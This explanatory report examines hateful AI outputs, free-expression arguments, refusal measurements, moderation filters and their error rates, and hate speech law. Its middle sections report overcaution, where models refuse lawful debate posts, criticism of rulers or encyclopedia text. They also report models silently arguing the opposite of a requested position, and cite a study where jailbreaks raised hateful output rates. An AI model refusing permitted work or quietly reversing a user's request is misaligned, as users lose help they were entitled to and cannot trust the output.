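Users have interests as both authors and readers. An author wants to put her own beliefs and attitudes into words. Bousquet (2022), in *Words That Harm*, follows the philosopher Joshua Cohen in calling this the expressive interest. If a model refuses to write a bigot's lines, a novelist can still write them herself, but she loses the model's help. That loss matters more to someone who writes in a second language or whose disability makes typing slow, and it grows as other people come to rely on the same help. If a campaigner's opponents can produce a leaflet in a minute and hers takes an evening, she is at a disadvantage.

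The European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information and ideas as well as to impart them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that restrictions on speech need a justification whenever people want to hear it, even if the speaker has no rights. This is the most promising basis for objecting to restrictions on models, because it does not depend on whether a model can speak. It also helps to distinguish hateful outputs that users request from those they don't. A user who asks what Nazi newspapers printed about Jews wants the answer, but blocking Grok's first remark about a stranger's Jewish-sounding surname would not have denied anyone information they had requested.

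Étienne Brown points out that a right to information can also support regulation. He uses Rubén Marciel's account, which bases the right on people's interest in being well informed and in having fellow citizens who know enough not to support unjust policies. One could conclude that governments should not regulate information, or that they should, for instance by requiring private media to present different views fairly. The same right might therefore forbid both of the imagined laws or require them. Hateful outputs directly affect the interest in having well-informed fellow citizens. If a chatbot convinces a man that some minority is criminal by nature, members of that minority have an interest in his learning otherwise, though a good correction might serve that interest better than a refusal.

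Another argument for protecting outputs is distrust of government. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that treating outputs as speech is clearly better than letting the government determine them, and the free speech group FIRE warns that if outputs had no protection, officials could mandate them. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel that officials' wish to control what people read was probably the largest danger, although she rejected both the view that everything is speech and the view that nothing is. This is a strong reason to be wary of laws about outputs, but it doesn't apply to a developer that chooses to refuse racist jokes.

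### What refusals cost users

The case against cautious developers has to rest on what their refusals prevent people from doing. Some users have good reasons to ask for hateful text. Novelists need bigoted characters, teachers need to explain how propaganda worked, and debaters need to practise arguing for positions they dislike. Companies' rules rarely make exceptions for them. The Future of Free Speech (2025) examined the terms of eight companies, seven of which had rules about hate speech. Only Google mentioned exceptions for education, science or art, and it didn't explain how it would apply them. DeepSeek prohibited content that is "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar". That rule would cover a good deal of respected fiction, and a novelist can't tell from it whether a particular scene would be allowed.

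Rules against hate can also interfere with ordinary political debate. Some people consider the argument that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments demeaning, while others see it as one side of a debate about fairness. If a model will write a post arguing for their inclusion but not one arguing against it, its developer has taken a side on behalf of all its users.

This matters more when a few companies make the decisions. The Future of Free Speech found in 2024 that every major free chatbot it examined had restrictive rules, and that most start-ups depended on Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Vague rules also make it harder for a company to resist informal pressure from officials, because it can't point to a clear standard when it refuses. The Oversight Board, the expert body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts, adds in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026)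 that many products run on the same underlying model. A bank's customer service tool and an independent writing app may share one. The app's maker may find it hard to override a restriction that the model's developer built in, and the app's users may not know whose restriction it is.

The concentration of power in a few companies is a good argument for clear, published rules but a weaker one for permissive rules, because those companies could spread contempt as widely as they could suppress debate. Users also have more choice than they did in 2024. A person at home who dislikes one chatbot's refusals can switch to another that refuses far less, although an employee whose firm has chosen the software usually can't.

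### How often models refuse

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has produced some of the most complete measurements of model refusals. It campaigns for free expression, and its prompts and scoring reflect that.

In January 2024, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) gave each of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 28 prompts. The prompts asked for the main arguments behind controversial claims, such as that white Protestants hold too much power in the United States, and for Facebook posts supporting and opposing them. The researchers call such claims "soft" hate speech, meaning speech that may hurt members of a group but doesn't aim to harm them and that international law doesn't treat as incitement. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts. They would often argue for one side of an issue but not the other, though the researchers call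 their evidence for this anecdotal.

Those chatbots are now outdated. *That Violates My Policies*, an October 2025 report by The Future of Free Speech, tested eight newer models with 64 prompts each, 24 asking for arguments and 40 for Facebook posts. The table shows how many prompts each model accepted.

| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | Same company in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
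| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

The comparison is rough because the researchers had expanded the set of prompts since 2024, but the increases for Google and Anthropic are too large to dismiss. Most models were more willing to explain a position than to write a post promoting it. It is sensible for developers to be careful about such posts, because they are ready to publish.

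These figures don't show how well a model handles hateful requests. The researchers chose only lawful, debatable topics, and a model willing to write anything would get full marks. Grok 4 got full marks about two months after an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler on X.

Counting refusals can also miss subtler restrictions. For another chapter of the report, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton used software to turn 50 American news headlines into 264 questions, and asked four models to answer both yes and no to each and to write a social media post for each side. The models never refused, but when asked to argue "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 argued "yes" in 22% of their posts, compared with 6% for Grok 4 and 3% for Gemini. This is arguably worse than a refusal, because users get no warning and a person in a hurry could publish the opposite of what she believes.

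Some of these reversals are easy to defend. All four models sometimes reversed the requested position on LGBT topics, where one request was for a post saying that people should feel ashamed of being bisexual. Other reversals look like mistakes, such as GPT-4o's on four of the five posts that should have argued against free speech. Greene and Shapiro count all of these as restrictions on free expression, so their totals combine censorship of opinions with reversals of requests to shame people.

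SpeechMap, an independent project that asks models to write contentious text, reported in a 2026 update that Grok 4.20 fulfilled 98.2% of requests when it wrote out its reasoning first, but only 62.6% when it didn't. SpeechMap suggests that training for reasoning can unintentionally change a model's willingness to comply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fulfilled 29%. The 2025 report used different prompts, so its 73% figure for Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't show that Anthropic became stricter. Scores also depend on the language model SpeechMap uses as a grader. When SpeechMap replaced the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 35% to 29% on the same answers.

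### Criticising governments

In March 2026, Oversight Board researchers looked for a different kind of unevenness by asking ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Other prompts asked for opinions or for text about political violence. The researchers repeated each prompt five times and collected 13,524 responses in total.

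On average, the models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Refusal rates varied widely between models, and The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* reports that Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyer requests. The researchers sent the prompts in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied, but Gemini 3 Pro still cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. Other models claimed to have a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles.

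The Oversight Board couldn't determine the cause of these refusals. A developer may have been trying to avoid trouble, or a model may have learned from its training text that criticising certain rulers is dangerous. Either way, the refusals don't protect anyone from hatred, since a king is not a protected group. Although they give no reason to drop rules against racist abuse, they are a good reason for developers to test what else their models have learned to avoid.

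Unequal refusals are harder to interpret when the topic does involve a protected group. A rule against disparaging people will affect one side of some debates more than the other, even if a company applies it fairly. For example, it will lead a model to refuse more requests from a campaign against immigration than from a campaign for it. That difference would be fair if the model refused only posts that describe immigrants as vermin, but unfair if it also refused a post proposing lower quotas.

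### Private text and public hatred

Writers who favor fewer restrictions also argue that chatbots are less dangerous than social media because an output goes only to the person who asked for it. The United Nations' Rabat Plan of Action lists six factors for deciding when incitement to hatred is serious enough to be a crime, including how widely the speech spreads. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt think spread is probably less worrying for chatbots, and they find it odd that chatbot companies' rules seem stricter than those of social networks.

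The argument works for a request that stays in the chat, but not for Grok's replies on X, which were public from the start, or for a user who wants 500 insults to post under different names. Private text can also be designed to persuade its reader. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. The experiment didn't test whether the text would have persuaded anyone.

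People can support restricting hateful speech and still accept that it has some value as speech. Bousquet accepts a free speech principle, on which restricting speech requires a stronger justification than restricting other activities, and thinks it applies even to racist hate speech. A woman handing out pamphlets that call Muslims inherently violent, for example, is expressing her beliefs and taking part in politics. But Bousquet thinks Muslims' right to equal status outweighs her right to distribute the pamphlets. Muslims stand to lose in many areas, including work, education and safety, while a restriction would take away only her freedom to express this kind of contempt.

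One pamphlet may not lower anyone's status very much. Bousquet responds by comparing it to a restaurant that turns away Black customers. Those customers could eat elsewhere, but nobody considers that a good reason to allow the restaurant to exclude them, because many such restaurants together would do great damage, and each one encourages others.

Bousquet's other examples are a man who shouts slurs at a Black woman on the subway, a man who preaches to white subway passengers about sending Black people back to Africa, and a public Facebook group that wants to continue the work of the Third Reich. In each case, the speakers confront their targets or address the public, so the argument extends easily to hateful outputs on a public platform. It is even stronger for an unprompted output, because no author's right to expression weighs against restricting it. The argument is harder to apply to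 private jokes because, unlike the restaurant, which turns away real customers, even a million private jokes exclude nobody unless their readers act differently afterwards.

Bousquet also considers Robert Simpson's objection that minorities may be better off hearing bigots speak, because then they know who wishes them harm. This has some force for human speech, but almost none for an insult that no person wanted the model to produce.

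### Behrensen's dilemma

Even someone who wants less hateful text might hesitate to improve the software that detects it. Behrensen (2023), in *Improving AI-mediated Hate Speech Detection*, points out that bigots use coded language to evade filters. Some on the German far right, for example, refer to refugees with a word that means "golden nugget". Dissidents in China and protesters in Iran also depend on coded language. If companies hired enough people who know each local context and corrected the software's biases until it reliably recognised coded contempt, a government could use it to recognise coded dissent, after declaring the dissent hateful or a form of support for terrorism. Behrensen concludes that there are good reasons both to improve detection and to put up with its flaws.

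The flaws in moderation tools protect dissidents less than one might hope. A censor may not mind deleting a thousand innocent messages to catch one call to protest, so crude tools already suit censors fairly well. A company that wants to be fair needs more accurate tools, particularly because crude ones keep removing posts by people who have reclaimed a slur.

It is also too late to withhold the technology for classifying text according to written policies. To count refusals, the Oversight Board's researchers wrote a definition for each kind of prompt and gave the definitions to a language model built to apply such policies. Its labels matched human judgement 97% of the time. Someone could use the same method to flag insults to the king by writing a definition of them.

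The dilemma Behrensen described for social networks also applies to chatbots, because a developer that can train a model to avoid racism can also train it to avoid politics. In the 2025 tests, only the DeepSeek and Alibaba models refused to explain the arguments for a position, and all of those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre. The temptation to restrict political output exists in democracies too. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025) describes pressure on American companies whose chatbots had ranked Trump last among presidents, though legal experts thought the companies were in a strong legal position. Requiring companies to publish their rules and disclose what governments ask of them, as the Oversight Board recommends, would help more than keeping detection bad, which would not prevent any of this.

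### Which requests a model should fulfil

A novelist writing a bigot's dialogue has the best claim to a permissive model. She has an interest in writing the scene, her readers have an interest in reading the book, and such dialogue in a novel is unlikely to threaten anyone's equal status. Engineers who need hateful sentences to test a filter also have a strong claim, since people who favour restriction need filters that work too. A member of a targeted group who wants a reclaimed slur in a poem for friends has a strong claim as well.

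A law that stopped a man from getting a demeaning joke from a language model at home would be hard to justify, because the joke reaches nobody else and he has an interest in expressing himself, however unattractively. But a developer is free to decline, and the man loses little if it does, since he can make up his own joke or find one elsewhere.

Arguments for free expression give almost no support to Grok's posts on X. No user had requested the first of them, and the neo-Nazis who requested more wanted them posted in public, where Bousquet's argument for restriction is strongest.

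The story generator that writes helpless heroines differs from a model that refuses, because it produces a story but not the one the user asked for. A user who asks for a female general and gets another woman waiting for rescue is in much the same position as someone who asks for a post against a policy and gets one in favour. Her interest as an author in telling the story she chose is a reason for the developer to correct the model.

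## How developers moderate outputs and how often they err

A developer may want a language model to write demeaning dialogue for a novelist but not to produce unprompted insults. To get this behavior, it can choose the training text, train the model on people's preferences, write instructions for the product, filter prompts and outputs, and decide what a reply should contain. A later measure can sometimes correct an earlier mistake, but several share the same weaknesses because they rely on the same kind of software.

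### Choosing the training text

A model imitates the text it learns from, so the earliest remedy is to remove hateful text from its training data. There is too much text for people to read, so developers use a classifier, a program that scores each passage for how hateful it looks, and discard passages that score above a cutoff. Shen, Wu and colleagues note in *HATEBENCH* (2025) that Google has used its Perspective tool this way.

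Filtering training data works best on open abuse. It does little about stereotypes, which are spread over millions of individually harmless sentences, such as a description of a nurse in a dress. Filtering also removes text that a developer should want to keep. If the classifier mistakes reclaimed slurs for attacks, it will discard the conversations of people who have reclaimed them, and the model will be trained on fewer examples of how those people talk. A model trained without any contemptuous text would probably also be bad at recognising contempt.

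The classifier's own training text can be strangely narrow. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) mentions a dataset of tweets in which a single author wrote 70% of the sexist examples and 90% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on those tweets may learn to recognise that author's writing instead of racism.

### Training on preferences

After the first stage of training, developers typically show people alternative outputs, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more of what those people prefer. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* introduced models trained with human feedback that were less toxic than GPT-3 and better at following instructions. Developers can also write down the values they want a model to have, as Anthropic does in *Claude’s Constitution*. That document plays a large part in training, though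 Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

This kind of training can carry over to requests nobody anticipated. A model that has learned to avoid contempt might avoid a new insult that a list of banned words would miss. But people can reward only what they notice. The prejudice against African American dialect that Hofmann and colleagues found is what one would expect if the feedback had dealt mainly with obvious cases.

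Preference training also leaves much of a model's ability to produce hateful text in place. Shen and colleagues prompted six models, all now old, for text about 34 groups. Half of the prompts invited something negative. The researchers then repeated all the prompts with two jailbreaks, instructions designed to get round a model's safeguards. Based on their counts, the models produced hateful text in about 9% of the ordinary attempts and 45% of the jailbroken ones.

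### Instructions and filters

A deployer can change a product's standing instructions in minutes, without retraining the model. A children's publisher might tell the model to avoid all insults, while a company that makes software for novelists might tell it to expect unpleasant characters. But instructions work only if the model follows them, and bad instructions can weaken the effects of good training. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts may have done this.

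Instructions from different people can also conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks these instructions in a chain of command. OpenAI (2025) made the ban on hateful content a root-level rule, which neither deployers nor users can override. The rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals is a default that users can override. For example, if a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to make fun of him, it should oblige.

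Filters are classifiers that run while people are using the product. Companies can build their own or rent them, and Google includes filters for toxic language and hate speech in the service that other developers use to access its Gemini models. A filter on prompts can stop a neo-Nazi's request before the model writes anything, but it would let through an innocent question that leads to a hateful answer. A filter on outputs can catch that answer, but it often has little information about the purpose of the text, so it may not be able to distinguish a threat in a novel from a threat in an email.

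Neither filter will detect that a story generator keeps writing helpless heroines, because each story passes when checked on its own. Filters also protect only the products that include them, and someone who downloads a model and runs it at home can usually leave the filter out.

### Refusing, answering in part and adding context

A model can refuse the hateful part of a request and still offer help. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn that excludes white people. The model should write it without the exclusion and explain why. In another, a user wants new taunts for a gay schoolmate, and the model should offer to think of jokes that don't put anyone down. Research cited in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) found that people generally prefer refusals that give a reason and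 suggest an alternative. Partial answers also make mistakes less harmful, since a user whom the model has misunderstood still gets something useful.

Adding context helps when the text is likely to stay in the conversation. OpenAI lets its models quote a 1930s antisemitic leaflet to a user who wants to know why such propaganda is harmful, if the reply identifies the source and criticises it. But it doesn't let them write a recruitment pamphlet for the Islamic State, even with a disclaimer at the top. This distinction is sensible because the user can copy the pamphlet without the disclaimer.

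### What the companies' rules prohibit

OpenAI's 2025 rule depends mainly on the text's content and whom it concerns. It covers slurs, insults and "any language that demeans or dehumanizes" people because of traits such as race, religion or disability, regardless of the user's intentions or the likelihood of harm. The rule also protects dominant groups, as the roommate advertisement shows. But OpenAI lets the model write an advertisement that excludes parents, whom it doesn't treat as a protected group.

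OpenAI's rule on hate makes an exception for depicting hateful content objectively in critical, analytical or educational contexts. A history lesson clearly qualifies, but a bigoted character in a novel fits less well, because his lines may have to sound sincere. An affectionate poem containing a reclaimed slur isn't obviously educational. The rule doesn't mention artistic contexts, although OpenAI's rule on erotica and gore does.

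OpenAI also allows models to translate, classify or correct text that the user supplies, even if the text is hateful, because the user already has it. Engineers testing a filter could therefore have a model label 5,000 hateful sentences, but the same exception wouldn't let the model write them. The poet could get help correcting the grammar of a poem that already contained the slur.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them, minimising harm, includes taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection explains how earlier conversations and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. That could help the novelist, because the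 eleven finished chapters are good evidence of the purpose of the twelfth.

The practical effect may be small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The 2025 examples about hate have the same fault, such as the one showing that a model shouldn't help a school bully.

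Anthropic focuses on what people do with its products. As of June 2026, its usage policy prohibited inciting, facilitating or promoting hateful behaviour, and engaging in or promoting discrimination based on protected attributes, including caste. Depicting bigotry in a novel doesn't promote it, and laughing alone at a demeaning joke arguably incites nobody. An earlier version of the policy prohibited encouraging hate speech or discriminatory practices "that could cause harm". Without those words, the company no longer has to argue about whether harm was likely. Slashdot's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had also banned sustained cruelty towards Claude itself, although the company acknowledges there is no evidence that Claude can suffer.

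Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* forbids people to generate or distribute content that facilitates hatred or hate speech. Text can facilitate hatred without being hateful, as a neutral list of the immigrants living on one street might, while a hateful sentence in a test file might only help improve a filter. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* set the different aim of avoiding outputs that could cause "real-world harm or offence". Offence is a much lower threshold than harm, since even a good novel could easily offend someone.

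Rules for users and rules for models cover different cases. If a user asks Grok an innocent question and gets an insult about Jews, only a rule about outputs applies, because the user has broken no rule about how to use the product. Meta and xAI have approached outputs very differently. Meta defined hate speech for one of its detectors as abuse directed at group characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation, while xAI's instructions to Grok in July 2025 encouraged bluntness.

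In *Appropriateness Is All You Need!* (2023), Kempt, Lavie and Nagel argue that developers rely too heavily on the idea of safety. They would judge a chatbot's utterances by whether they suit the discussion and are socially and morally appropriate. This standard handles differences between products well. For example, a novelist's writing assistant should be able to write a bigot's dialogue, but a bank's chatbot should not, even if the dialogue is harmless. The standard is less helpful for a general-purpose chatbot, which may answer a banking question and then help write a novel. People also disagree about what is appropriate at least as much as about what is hateful.

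### What filters get wrong

Different filters often classify the same text differently. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven systems on 1.3 million artificial sentences, in a study described in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. They tested the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). Each sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a phrase that was usually hateful. Some sentences also encouraged hostility, exclusion or violence.

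Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to call a sentence hateful, while GPT-4o and Perspective were the most measured. The systems agreed more about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, class and personal interests. Some of that disagreement is unsurprising, since companies don't usually treat personal interests as a protected trait. But verdicts on statements about Christians also varied widely, even though religion is one of the traits companies most commonly protect.

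Some test sentences praised a group while referring to it by a slur. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated these sentences as harmful, while the other systems seemed to judge them by their overall sentiment. Both approaches will sometimes be wrong. An outsider who uses a slur to praise a group may still demean its members, but a member who says the same thing to friends probably doesn't.

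The comparison measures only how often the systems disagree. If one flags a sentence and another passes it, at least one has erred by any given standard, but the comparison doesn't show which. Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems' verdicts with human judgements. The sentences in the comparison are also more regular than most that people write.

Hartmann and colleagues tested for mistakes more directly by sending about five million queries, drawn from four existing datasets, to five commercial filters, two from Google and one each from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. The filters relied heavily on words that name groups, such as "black", so they tended to flag harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also tended to flag reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, which often has to repeat part of what it answers.

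Relying on group names also causes the opposite mistake. All five filters missed too much implicit hate, meaning contempt conveyed through stereotypes, irony or coded language, especially when it concerned LGBTQIA+ people. One sentence in the test data claims that people's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin. It contains no slur and names no race, but its meaning is clear. A filter that reacts to "Muslim" but misses this sentence is detecting subjects that often appear in hateful text, not what makes the text hateful. OpenAI's and Amazon's filters did slightly better than the rest, and companies may have improved these services since then.

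Developers also need filters that recognise machine-written hate, which may not read like the human posts most detectors were trained on. Shen and colleagues tested eight detectors on 7,838 outputs from the six models. Three of the researchers had labelled the outputs, 3,641 of them as hateful. The labellers agreed with each other far more (alpha 0.846) than the community members who judged reclaimed slurs for Chance and colleagues. But they were specialists applying a single definition, and hateful outputs from a jailbreak are probably easier to recognise than jokes between friends.

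The researchers scored each detector with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the proportion of flagged texts that really are hateful, and recall is the proportion of hateful texts that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each detector's score is the average of two figures, one for hateful texts and one for harmless ones. A perfect detector would score 1. TweetHate, a freely available detector, scored highest at 0.864, followed by OpenAI's moderation service at 0.852. Perspective scored 0.821.

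Those averages don't show how sharply scores fell between two generations of OpenAI's models. Perspective scored 0.878 on outputs from GPT-3.5 but only 0.621 on outputs from GPT-4, and OpenAI's own service scored 0.658 on GPT-4. One reason was that GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless samples, sometimes to praise a group more emphatically, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless samples but only 46.3% of GPT-4's, wrongly flagging the rest. GPT-4 is now out of date, and newer detectors may do better, but a company can't assume that a filter tested on one model will work on the next.

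### How refusals change over time and between languages

A model's own refusals can also be mistakes. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman to track refusals. They collected 3,121 passages, mostly from Wikipedia, about 421 social issues, and repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to reproduce them. They also ran the passages through OpenAI's moderation service. Encyclopedia articles are about as innocuous as text on abortion or religion can be, so most refusals were probably unjustified.

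The rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across systems. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. Other changes came without an announcement. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel in August 2025, and early the next month GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion medication. Dai and colleagues point to news events at the time but can't establish that these caused the changes. Their results show that a test of a model can go out of date even if the model's name stays the same.

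These percentages are much lower than the refusal rates that The Future of Free Speech and the Oversight Board found, because asking a model to repeat an encyclopedia article is much less provocative than asking it to write a polemic or a protest flyer. The test would also miss a model that repeats an article about Judaism perfectly but gives a bigoted answer to a question about it.

In March 2026, during a war with Iran, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight prompts in English and Persian and collected 800 responses. All four were worse at recognising and rejecting antisemitic ideas in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*.

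One prompt used a Persian adjective well known as an insult to ask whether American behaviour towards Iran had been like that of Jews. In Persian, the chatbots treated this as a question about international relations and rarely mentioned antisemitism. When asked whether Iran spreads antisemitism, they nearly always said yes in English but gave vaguer answers in Persian. ChatGPT supplied almost 300 links with its English answers and none with its Persian ones.

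The ADL judged whether chatbots rejected hateful premises, not whether they produced hateful text of their own. Some of its prompts also mixed antisemitic tropes with foreign policy questions on which people legitimately disagree, so the results depend partly on its standards. Even so, there is no good reason for an answer to become vaguer when the user writes in Persian. Models learn from far more English than Persian, and if developers also collect most of their human feedback in English, the weakness would persist through both stages of training. A filter built to detect only English insults will also miss their Persian equivalents.

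### Why most blocked outputs can be harmless

When hateful outputs are rare, most of the outputs that even an accurate filter blocks aren't hateful. Suppose a chatbot produces 10 million outputs, 1 in 10,000 of which is hateful, and a filter catches 95% of the hateful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would block 950 hateful outputs and about 100,000 others. These figures are invented, but the filter would be much better than Perspective was on GPT-4's outputs.

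| | Hateful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 99,990 | 100,940 |
| Released | 50 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The filter blocks 950 of the 1,000 hateful outputs, but it also blocks 99,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the outputs it blocks are hateful. Harmless outputs are so common that the 1% wrongly flagged far outnumber all the hateful ones. For at least half of the blocked outputs to be hateful, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless outputs.

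This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because researchers include so many hateful examples in them. About 46% of Shen and colleagues' samples were hateful. On a collection like that, nearly 99% of the texts that the same imaginary filter blocked would be hateful. A vendor can therefore advertise a high precision figure that is of little use to someone deploying the filter on an ordinary chatbot.

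One remedy is to send flagged outputs to a second filter. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would block about 903 hateful outputs and 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly half of the blocks would be correct. But the two filters' mistakes are probably related. If both react to the word "Muslim", the second will repeat many of the first one's errors. Those errors also won't affect all users equally. A Muslim woman asking for help with a talk about her faith would have harmless outputs blocked more often than someone asking about gardening.

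### Where to set the threshold

A company can make a filter stricter or more lenient by changing the score at which it blocks. Let p be the probability that an output is hateful, C the cost of blocking a harmless output, and H the cost of releasing a hateful one. Assume for simplicity that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the output is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Releasing is a mistake only if the output is hateful, so its expected cost is pH. Blocking is better when

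pH > (1 − p)C

and solving for p gives

p > C / (C + H)

If releasing a hateful output is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block only outputs that are more than 50% likely to be hateful. That threshold falls to 10% if releasing a hateful output is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. In the example, the average blocked output has a 0.94% chance of being hateful, so blocking the whole batch is better than releasing it only if releasing a hateful output is more than about 105 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That might be true for replies that appear automatically on a social network, but it's hard to believe for a private writing assistant.

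The formula requires a probability, and a filter's score may not be one. A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of outputs with that score are hateful, especially if the vendor tuned the filter on data containing far more hate than the deployer's product generates. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that vendors give customers better guidance on setting thresholds. A deployer can also check the scores by having people label a random sample of outputs in each score range, though in the rarest categories they would have to read many harmless outputs to find a few hateful ones.

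A company with a good way of answering in part should refuse outright much less often, which is a stronger reason to offer partial answers than politeness. Suppose that a miss does 9 times as much harm (H) as a wrongful block (C), and that a partial answer does a fifth of the harm of a full block if the request is harmless and a tenth of the harm of a full answer if it is hateful. If p is the probability that the request is hateful, the expected harm of a partial answer is 0.2(1 − p)C + 0.1pH. A full answer is then best when p is below about 2.4%, a partial answer is best between 2.4% and 47%, and a refusal is best above that. If the only choices were a full answer and a refusal, refusal would be best whenever p was above 10%.

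### How bad a miss is

The formula doesn't say how large H is, and moral accounts of hateful speech give different answers.

On a harm-based account, H depends on who is likely to read the output and what they will do. It is high for an antisemitic reply shown to millions of people on X, and quite high for an unprompted insult to the user's own religion. It is low for a test file that a few engineers will read, and perhaps also for a joke that a man enjoys alone. A company that accepts this account should use different thresholds in different products, with a lower one for public replies. It also has to work with poor evidence, because nobody has measured most of these harms.

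An attitude-based account gives a surprisingly low H for the insult nobody wanted, at least if models have no attitudes, because no one has endorsed any contempt. It doesn't raise H much for the private joke either, because the man has already made his request by the time the joke is blocked. The account applies more naturally to the company's choice of threshold. If a company knows that its filter misses insults against one group and keeps the threshold high to avoid complaints, that choice shows how little it cares about the group.

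On a meaning-based account, H depends on what the output publicly conveys, so it does not fall just because readers are unbothered. For Deborah Hellman, H also depends on the power behind the output, so the same sentence could have a higher H in a large company's chatbot than in a hobbyist's program. H could also be higher for an insult with a long history of use against a subordinated group, which would justify blocking that insult at a lower probability than a newly invented one.

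Anyone who wants to keep the chatbot running has to accept some finite H, even someone who objects to assigning a number to demeaning speech because they think it is wrong in itself. As H grows without limit, the threshold falls towards zero. Almost any output has some tiny chance of being hateful, so the company would have to block practically everything. DiFranco and Morgan avoid this result because they hold that other considerations can outweigh the wrong of expressing contempt.

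C also raises moral questions. Blocking a Black user's friendly message because it looks like an attack on Black people can be insulting, particularly if it happens every week, whereas blocking a recipe is a nuisance. A meaning-based account may therefore give C a high value in the cases where filters make the most mistakes.

No threshold will solve the problem of helpless heroines in stories, because each story has an H close to zero on any of these accounts. The developer has to change the model's training or instructions instead.

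## What the law requires

The law leaves most decisions about filters and refusals to the company. Legislators wrote hate speech offences for human speakers, so an output that nobody wrote or wanted can meet the definition of a crime even when there is nobody to convict. Newer laws on online platforms and AI depend less on anyone's state of mind, but they contain little about hateful text.

### How hate speech offences are built

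The United States has no general offence of hate speech. Under the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) decision, a state can punish someone for advocating violence only if he is trying to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. To convict someone of making a threat, prosecutors must show that he at least consciously disregarded the risk that people would find his words threatening. A state may also ban fighting words, which are insults likely to provoke violence on the spot. But as Salib explains in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, it may not ban only the racist ones, because the Court treats even racism as a viewpoint and almost never lets the government penalise one viewpoint.

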